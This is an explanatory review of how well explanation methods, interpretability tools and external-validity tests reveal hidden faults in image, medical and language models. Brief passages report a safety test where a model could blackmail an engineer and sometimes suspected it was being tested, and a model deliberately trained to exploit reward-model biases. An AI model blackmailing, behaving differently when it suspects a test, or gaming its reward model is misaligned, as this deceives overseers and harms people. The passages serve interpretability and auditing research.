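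None of the four explainers handled the blur adequately. Even on marked images, their match to the ideal explanation did not exceed 0.35 in any task.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four explainers scored below 0.4 on hand X-rays, so the faulty and sound models' explanations looked different. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explainers would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. An inspector might indeed not recognise the difference as a sign of a fault, especially if two sound models also tend to get different heatmaps. None of these figures is an error rate, so a false-alarm score of 0.5 does not mean that people would reject half of all sound models.

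TCAV, which tests concepts that people choose, was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist, the scores did not reliably separate faulty models from sound ones. A related method cuts images into segments and treats those as the concepts, so that people don't have to choose them, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

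### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, some saw TCAV scores, some saw the training images that had most influenced the output, and some saw only the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

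| | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The faulty model's median rating was below the middle of the scale only among people who knew what to look for and had TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other explanations were ineffective, which seems slightly too harsh. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. These explanations apparently made people hesitate, though not enough to reject the model.

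Among people who had no warning, the influential training images were instead associated with lower ratings for both the sound model and the faulty one. The images seem to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. This evidence is weak, though, because the 200 people were spread over 16 combinations of explanation, model and warning, and a median on a five-point scale doesn't show how much the ratings varied.

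### Putting a trained classifier in the inspector's place

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain signs of a fault that people miss. They replaced the human inspector with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether it came from a faulty model. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer's divergence score, and random guessing would give 0.5.

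The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and added a small square, a stripe or faint noise to the images in one class. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 faulty and 70 sound models, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

| | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
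|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes: square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes: stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes: noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes: square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes: stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes: noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every explainer did better than guessing. More surprisingly, the heatmaps for 3D shapes revealed faulty models at least 98% of the time, even on images that had no mark and belonged to a different class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would show a person the model was faulty.

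They also criticised the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They compared an invented perfect heatmap explainer with one that produced pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect explainer scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. Both scored 0.99 or more on the false-alarm measure. Their divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51, which makes it much clearer that the noise was worthless. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the similarity figures, though it doesn't affect the ratings that people gave in the study of 200.

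The two papers can both be right because they gave their inspectors very different help. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had seen explanations from 140 models, each labelled as faulty or sound, and all the faulty ones had the same fault. It did not need a description of that fault. A hospital inspecting a single model has no such collection, and to build one it would have to plant the fault it was worried about. The experiment also does not test whether a classifier that has learned to recognise models with a square could recognise models with a stripe. Explanations can therefore contain information about a fault even when people have no way to use that information.

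The classifier may also have learned to detect something other than reliance on the mark. The faulty and sound models learned from different images, which could have caused differences throughout their heatmaps. In a real comparison, two sound models from different hospitals would also have learned from different images, so a classifier of this kind might wrongly label one of them faulty.

### Newer tests of planted and suspected faults

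Models do not always learn the faults that researchers try to plant in them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five target sounds with misleading background sounds, such as birds with wind, and tested each model with and without the background. For four of the pairs, the model did significantly worse without the background. For dogs paired with clocks, there was no sign that the model had learned the shortcut. Without this check, researchers would have marked an explainer wrong for finding no shortcut in that model.

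*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar check to suspected shortcuts in text classifiers. Suppose a model is suspected of treating the word "refund" as a sign of a complaint. The method collects texts that contain the word but are not complaints, and measures how often the model labels them complaints. If that rate is significantly higher than the rate for texts without the word, the method tests the suspected shortcut further. Otherwise, it drops it. This rules out some false alarms with little effort, but a person or another method has to suggest the word first.

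*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy, a tool meant to suggest possible faults. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of many images into groups, in the hope that each group corresponds to one strategy the model uses. It worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the misleading pattern. Explanation-based methods for correcting faulty models generally did better than other methods, but most of the methods compared need labels showing which images contain the misleading feature, so somebody must already have identified it.

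### Whether explanations change people's trust

A better explainer helps only if people act on what it shows. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Most groups also saw a guess that always came from the same good model. Some saw that model's heatmap, which mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines of the face. Others saw a heatmap from a different model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or a random heatmap that highlighted the edges of the photograph.

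| What people saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the explanations seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the photograph | 10.0 | – |
| The model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and the background model's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's guess helped, but the heatmaps made no significant difference to accuracy or to how closely people followed the model. Giving the model a name, Pat, and a friendly picture also lowered the error to 8.0. The results are compatible with random heatmaps moving people's answers up to about a year and a half further from the model's, so the trial could have missed moderate effects. Still, people rated even the random heatmaps as fairly reasonable. Ignoring a bad explanation did no harm here because the model was good, but people who react so little to bad explanations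 would also keep using a faulty model.

Explanations left most of the harm in place when clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with the help of deliberately biased models, even though the features were familiar to them. In this randomised study by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues, 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not, according to The Hospitalist. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased models lowered accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations showed a model was using irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

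Explanations also seem to add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The second rise was not statistically significant.

The most encouraging results come from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which tested understanding instead of trust. After studying examples of a model's outputs, 1,150 people had to predict its outputs for new images. One model told wolves from huskies by the image background. In the final round, people who had studied it without explanations were right 63% of the time, compared with 84% for people who had studied the best heatmaps. Explanations also helped people predict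 a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, which untrained people find hard. In the final round, SmoothGrad heatmaps raised their accuracy from 79% to 86%. So heatmaps can teach people something about an unfamiliar strategy, at least when it uses visible details such as veins and leaf edges.

No explainer helped people with photographs of two kinds of fox that a model often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for, which is not enough when both foxes have similar ears in the same place. They also found that explainers with better scores on a standard test of faithfulness were not more useful to people.

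On this evidence, people miss faults more readily than they raise false alarms, at least when nobody has warned them. But none of these studies measured how people respond to a sound model that gets its advantage from a feature that experts consider harmless. A doctor with firm views about cluster B may react to a heatmap much more strongly than someone guessing ages.

Disagreement between explainers could also cause false alarms. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people who see conflicting explanations trust a system less and may reject it altogether. Yet two explainers can disagree even when both are faithful. LIME and SHAP (which divides the output among the features) rest on different assumptions, so we should expect them to give different scores.

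### A theorem about feature attribution

Some of these failures are not the fault of any particular explainer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on all feature attributions that have two properties. The first is completeness, which requires the scores to satisfy

Σ Φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

Here Φⱼ is the score of feature *j*, *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the case being explained, and E[*f*(*X*)] is its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline. The other property, linearity, requires that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which many people consider an advantage.

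Suppose an inspector uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to small changes in one feature, such as the brightness of a tag. The inspector's sensitivity is the probability of correctly saying yes when the model responds, and the specificity is the probability of correctly saying no when it does not. Bilodeau and colleagues take both for the model on which the inspector does worst. The theorem then says that

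specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

An invented example shows why. Its single feature is 1 in the case at hand and 0 in the only reference case. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

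| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score | Responds near 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| R | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |

P and Q get the same score, although only Q responds to small changes. Q and R behave identically near 1, but R scores zero because of its output at 0, which is far from the case the inspector cares about.

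The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the case, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range that interests the inspector. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions that can take any form near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

Training may rarely produce models as awkward as R, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at identifying which features affected the output and at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise it. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did much better than chance on images, but the researchers treated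 each pixel as a feature, and people seldom want to know about a single pixel.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the usual attributions recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, by definition, correctly shows how a model responds to a sufficiently small change in its input. The theorem also does not cover LIME, which is not both complete and linear, but LIME may still be unreliable.

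The most dependable escape is to skip the scores and query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the inspector wants to detect a response of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If the inspector tries *n* random values, the probability of detecting such a response is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect it with a probability of about 92% and never flag a model that does not respond at all. The number of queries needed grows very quickly with the number of features that must vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. The inspector must also decide which features to vary, so this method does not help with a fault nobody suspects.

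Other theorems give different limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple models when the features work as a group, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this failure. For example, a single score for the pair of protein clusters could avoid the error that came from giving each cluster its own weight.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked how much an explanation of one case narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both it and the prediction form a less complex set than the models that fit the prediction alone. If the model could be any smooth function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function can still bend in any way elsewhere. Gradients become informative if the developer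 can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are small. SHAP and Anchors are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold for all similar cases. A regulator could reasonably ask for such guarantees, though they may be hardest to give for the models that people most want explained.

### From a warning to a decision

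Even when an explainer does better than guessing, most of the systems it flags can be sound. In an invented example, a regulator examines 1,000 systems, of which 200 are faulty. An inspection based on explanations flags 70% of the faulty systems (140) and 40% of the sound ones (320).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

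Of the 460 flagged systems, 320 (about 70%) are sound. Of the 540 unflagged systems, 60 (11%) are faulty. A flag raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 30%, but a regulator who rejected every flagged system would reject more than two sound systems for each faulty one. This is largely because sound systems are so common. If half of the 1,000 systems were faulty, the same inspection would flag 350 faulty systems and 200 sound ones, so most of the flags would be correct.

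Whether to reject a flagged system therefore depends on how large a loss each error causes. Let the loss from rejecting a sound system be 1 and the loss from accepting a faulty one be *C*. Accepting every system gives a total loss of 200*C*, rejecting every system gives 800, and rejecting only the flagged ones gives 320 + 60*C*.

| Cost of accepting a faulty system | Accept all | Reject only flagged systems | Reject all |
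|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 380 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 620 | 800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 920 | 800 |

Among flagged systems, 320 are sound for every 140 that are faulty, so rejecting them is better than accepting them only if *C* is above 320/140, or about 2.3. Among systems without a flag, 480 are sound for every 60 that are faulty, so rejecting them is better only if *C* is above 480/60 = 8. Between 2.3 and 8, the regulator should follow the explanations, rejecting flagged systems and accepting the rest. The explanations make no difference outside that range, because the regulator should accept every system if *C* is below 2.3 and reject every system if it is above 8.

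With a more accurate inspection, following the warnings would be worthwhile over a wider range of *C*. If the inspection flagged 80% of faulty systems and 20% of sound ones, half of its warnings would be right, and that range would run from 1 to 16. No study has measured these rates for systems that hospitals or regulators inspect, so nobody knows which example is more realistic.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the alternatives. If the doctor rejects the model that uses cluster A but can use one that relies on B, the result is about two extra mistakes in every 1,000 healthy cells. If the only alternative is an oncologist who can hardly see A, many patients could miss an early diagnosis.

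## What an incomplete account of a model's internals leaves open

Explainers such as LIME describe how a model's output depends on its input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the calculation in between, and researchers now apply it mostly to language models. A complete description of that calculation might reveal any fault the model has. Existing descriptions of large models are partial, so a regulator who finds nothing wrong in the described part still has to decide what to assume about the rest.

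### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave over

At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Colin and colleagues used on image models, rewrites the activation *x* as

*x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + ε.

Each *d* is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learned from many activations. Each *a* is the strength of that direction in this activation, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one input. The error term ε is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. Researchers usually label a direction by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

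Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It reconstructs the activation as (3, 4, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 1) and captures 25/26, or about 96%, of the activation's squared length. But if a later layer makes the model reject a loan application whenever the third number is above 0.5, the decision depends entirely on the missing 4%. And if nobody has labeled the second direction, people don't fully understand even the part that the autoencoder reproduces.

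An unlabelled direction could be a familiar feature that nobody has recognised yet, an unfamiliar one, or an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. Accidents seem to be common in a related tool, the transcoder, which predicts the output of a block of the network from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders trained from different random starting points. Roughly 30% of features had a close match in another training run when the transcoders had about 32,000 features, but only 2% did when they had about a million. At the smaller size, most of the features that recurred corresponded to single units of the original network.

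The other features still have some value. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. The feature responded to the phrase itself about 76% of the time, while the best single units almost never did. An inspector who examined only the units would miss such features, but still can't treat a transcoder's list of features as an inventory of the model.

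### How much circuit tracing accounts for

*Circuit Tracing* describes how to follow a language model's calculation from a prompt to the predicted next word. Researchers replace blocks of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to any later layer. They then draw a graph of how strongly the prompt's words, the features and the transcoder's errors influence one another and the output.

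Researchers can make the substitute behave exactly like the original model on a single prompt by adding its errors back in. But the errors are specific to that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, so the exact match does not extend to other prompts. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the original work, the largest substitute's most likely next word matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

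Newer transcoders still leave much unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. The best design that worked on new text left 27% of the variation in the blocks' outputs unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder shift features towards the harder layers reduced the error there by less than two percentage points.

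Researchers also score the graphs themselves on completeness and replacement, two measures that *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines. Completeness is the share of the influence on each point in the graph that comes from features or words instead of errors, with more weight on points that matter more to the output. Replacement is the share of whole paths from prompt to output that avoid errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for two small models. Replacement is expected to be lower because a path must avoid errors at every step. If 95% of the influence at each step came from features, a path with four steps would avoid errors 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

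None of these figures measures the share of the model's behaviour that people understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a substitute that kept only a block's most active units and applied a small trained correction. It reproduced the block's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders reproduce apparently makes little difference to the model's predictions.

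Conversely, an account can get the likely answers right while omitting most of the calculation. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next words. A fault that appears only in rare outputs could easily lie outside that part.

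### Matching outputs and matching steps

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the model's at each layer. If only the outputs match, the explanation may fail on inputs unlike those researchers tested.

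Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example. The original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using the rule

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. A transcoder trained to imitate this network normally found the same rule. Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network treats the list like any other.

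A simplified version shows how this could mislead someone. The feature's strength is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), and the feature adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated list, the strength is 1 and the answer (1, 1, 1) is correct. For an input that begins (1.5, 1.5, 0), the strength is also 1, so the feature adds 1 to the third output, where the correct answer is 0. Unless other features cancel this error, the transcoder will predict an output that the network does not produce.

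Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network responds to small changes in its input. The work is preliminary, but Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same comparison to transcoders for real language models. Features that corresponded to single units matched the original's responses fairly well, and much better than the other features did.

Transcoders have to predict the correct result after every layer, which limits how far their steps can differ from the model's. This limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because an early feature can supply the results of later layers directly. Suppose a model works out whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and then whether both pairs differ. If each letter is either 0 or 1, four combinations give the answer "yes". A transcoder could memorise these four and skip the intermediate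 step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a small logical network whose real steps were known. An inspector who relied on such a transcoder could wrongly conclude that the model looks up its answer instead of working it out.

### Turning activations into text

Two methods from 2026 express activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains language models in pairs. One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

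The texts have helped explain real failures. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, such as Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

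The texts also contain many false statements, and further training did not make them rarer. For a passage about Korean history, one text named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the texts for neighbouring words. Reading the passage lets people check claims about the model's input, but not claims about what the model believes.

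The method writes about 500 words or word pieces for each activation, so it is impractical for whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 of these. In one safety test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. This suspicion appeared less often in the method's texts than in the model's own answers, apparently because the researchers examined only 50 positions in each long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that models may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour someone has planted.

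The other method, the Jacobian lens, lists words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by the matrix

*J* = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*],

where *h* is the activation at one layer and *h*(final) is the activation at the last layer. The fraction measures how much the final numbers change when the earlier ones change slightly, and E is an average over positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's own output step then converts the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

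The lens can reveal intermediate results that a model doesn't write out. When researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared among the lens's top words at some layers and "seven" at later ones. But the part of an activation that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variation.

That small part has a large effect on what a model can report. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens can express, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in the expressible part of a different concept. The new concept was then among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest instead.

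However, a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. In one experiment, a model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. An inspector who looked for "past" during the first task would therefore have missed information the model was using to choose its words. Unfamiliar features are even harder to detect, because the basic version of the lens only covers concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

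### What an empty search is worth

An inspector can show that a model relies on a hospital tag by finding a feature that responds to the tag and showing that switching the feature off changes diagnoses, however much of the model remains unexplained. If the inspector finds no such feature, they have learned only about the parts of the model they searched.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a certain kind of fault. A search covers half of the places where the fault could be, detects 80% of the faults in that half, and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are faulty, and 100 of those have the fault in the half that the search covers. The search finds 80 faults and misses 120. It also finds nothing in the 800 sound models, so 120 of the 920 models in which it finds nothing are faulty. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of a fault only from 20% to about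 13%.

In general, if *p* is the probability of a fault before the search, *c* the share of possible faults that the search covers and *d* the detection rate there, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*).

| Share covered | Detection rate in that share | Probability of a fault after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 11.1% |
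| 90% | 80% | 6.5% |
| 98% | 98% | 1.0% |

Even a perfect search of half the model would leave an 11% probability of a fault. Searching a new part of the model then makes more sense than searching the same half more carefully.

Nobody knows the coverage for a real model. The share of variation that a method reproduces is not a sound estimate of it, because faults may not be spread evenly across that variation. In the loan example, the autoencoder reproduced 96% of the activation but missed the number that decided the outcome. Searches that start from familiar concepts may cover familiar faults much better than unfamiliar ones. If only a fifth of the possible faults lay where the inspector looked, a search that had the same detection rate and found nothing would still leave a 17% probability of a fault.

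A positive result needs checking too. If the search also flagged 5% of the sound models, there would be 40 false alarms alongside the 80 real faults, and a flag would raise the probability of a fault to 67%. An inspector could eliminate many of the false alarms by switching off the suspected feature and watching the output. When a search finds nothing, the inspector has no comparable test and can only search more.

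Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how a search can find nothing even when a model has a fault. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Texts from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the reward model's biases. Texts from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the reward model. A sparse autoencoder also found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model biases.

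Someone who used the autoencoder, or read only the later layer, would have noticed some odd habits but missed their common cause. With texts from the earlier layer, AI agents could identify the cause even without access to the training data. In Qwen3-8B, transcoders also leave the most unexplained in the layers around the middle, although results from one model may not apply to another.

### Studying a feature without naming it

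Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to conclude that models have room for concepts people cannot describe. They propose studying such concepts by separating the identification of a feature from its interpretation. Researchers would look for a pattern of internal activity that recurs reliably across many inputs, change its strength, and measure the effect. They would ask what the pattern means only afterwards, and the experiment would be useful even if nobody could answer.

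The basic test is whether

P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*)).

Here *Z* is the strength of the pattern and *Y* is a measurable outcome, such as whether the model refuses a request. "Do" means researchers set the strength themselves instead of waiting for inputs that produce it. To switch the pattern off, they set its strength to a reference value. This value need not be zero, because zero may not mean the pattern is absent.

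Changing almost anything inside a model can disturb its output, so the test needs controls. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the pattern with random directions of the same size, checking that the model's output is still fluent, and repeating the test on other inputs. The data should also be new, because anyone who tries enough patterns and outcomes will find a striking coincidence. Even a pattern with an obvious label needs this test. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues in which features from sparse autoencoders tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's calculation.

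Suppose a cancer model flags 300 of 1,000 cells, and researchers find an internal feature that they can identify only by its number, 4,127. When they switch it off, the model flags 210 cells. When they instead remove random directions of the same size, the model flags 290 on average, so about 80 of the flags seem to depend on this feature in particular. A hospital could look at which cells activate the feature, check whether it is more active in the hospital's own images than in the training images, and watch for changes once the model is in use.

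Researchers could run a similar test on the error term, which is everything a sparse autoencoder fails to explain, by deleting it and counting how many of the model's decisions change. If few did, the error term would matter less for cases like the ones tested, though it might still affect decisions in unusual ones.

Sometimes a feature's effects would be enough to reject a model. If switching on feature 4,127 made the model stop flagging cancer in patients from one hospital ward, people could see the problem without knowing what the feature represents. Approving a model on this basis is much harder, because researchers choose which outcomes to measure and would miss a harmful effect on any other outcome, or on patients not included in the test. They also have to find a feature before they can switch it on or off, so they would miss the effects of any feature their search did not find.

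The experiment measures how much the model relies on feature 4,127, so it would also give the same numbers whether the feature tracked cluster A or the residue of a laboratory stain. Finding out whether the 80 cells were cancerous, and whether the feature would pick out cancerous cells at another hospital, requires evidence about the patients.

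## Testing an unfamiliar feature without understanding it

A hospital that knows a model's internal feature only as number 4,127 can still gather evidence about whether it is a reliable sign of cancer. It can run the model on patients from other hospitals, or change the conditions that might produce the feature by accident. It can also compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not, or check the model's answers one at a time.

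### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks, which turned out to rely partly on side markers. Their first collection of X-rays had 408 images of infected patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images of other patients from one American hospital. The second came from one region of Spain and had 1,596 images of infected patients and 96,270 of others.

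In the first collection, any consistent difference between the two sources perfectly predicted whether a patient was infected. The networks did well on new images from the same collection but lost about half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own collection and badly on the other, although the infected and uninfected Spanish patients came from the same region.

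DeGrave and colleagues considered less worrying explanations for the gap. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler ones did no better. Another was that many of the infected Spanish patients had nothing visible in their lungs, so no model could have recognised them. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

A hospital could run this test without knowing what the networks were using, and it would have caught the fault that was missed. But a model can also pass the test by relying on something that is the same at every hospital. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions models that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the model could do well there and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

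DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both collections. Networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. These clues could therefore explain some of the performance that remained at new hospitals, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19. Models that infer race from X-rays had likewise passed tests at other hospitals before researchers found that imaging settings were part of the signal.

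### Editing the image and changing the conditions

To find out what their networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. They then measured the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the network's odds for COVID-19. The uninfected patient's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Odds of 1 to 1,000, for example, would become about 1,000 to 1. The infected patient's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

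Any edit might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If *r* of *n* random edits have a larger effect than the edit being tested, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The reported p-values imply that none of the random swaps lowered the infected patient's score as much as swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the uninfected patient's score more. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

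The networks relied on some real signs of COVID-19 as well as accidental features of the images. DeGrave and colleagues trained another system to edit X-rays of uninfected patients to look convincingly like X-rays of infected patients. The system made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the images. The COVID-19 networks usually changed their answers to match the edited images, but that does not show how much each edit contributed.

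These experiments worked because people could see a marker and cut it out. When they can't see the feature, they can cover whole regions of the image, but the result may be harder to interpret. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports that covering parts of chest X-rays produced strong evidence of shortcuts. The same test showed no sign of a shortcut in models that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The paper warns that a model can look at the right region and still use the wrong feature within it.

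Another approach tests the data for particular shortcuts before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each trained to separate infected from uninfected patients using one property of the image. Models using sharpness and contrast succeeded in a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections put together by medical professionals. The result is reassuring about sharpness and contrast in those three collections, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that nobody tested.

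If people cannot see a feature at all, researchers can still test it by changing the conditions that might have produced it. They could cut neighbouring slices from the same tumours, stain them in two laboratories, and use the model to measure cluster A in each. If A appeared only in slices from one laboratory, it would probably be an artefact of the staining. If it appeared equally in both, the choice of laboratory could not explain it. The researchers could run this test without recognising A, but they would first have to suspect that the laboratory mattered. They would still have to follow the patients to learn whether A was a sign of cancer.

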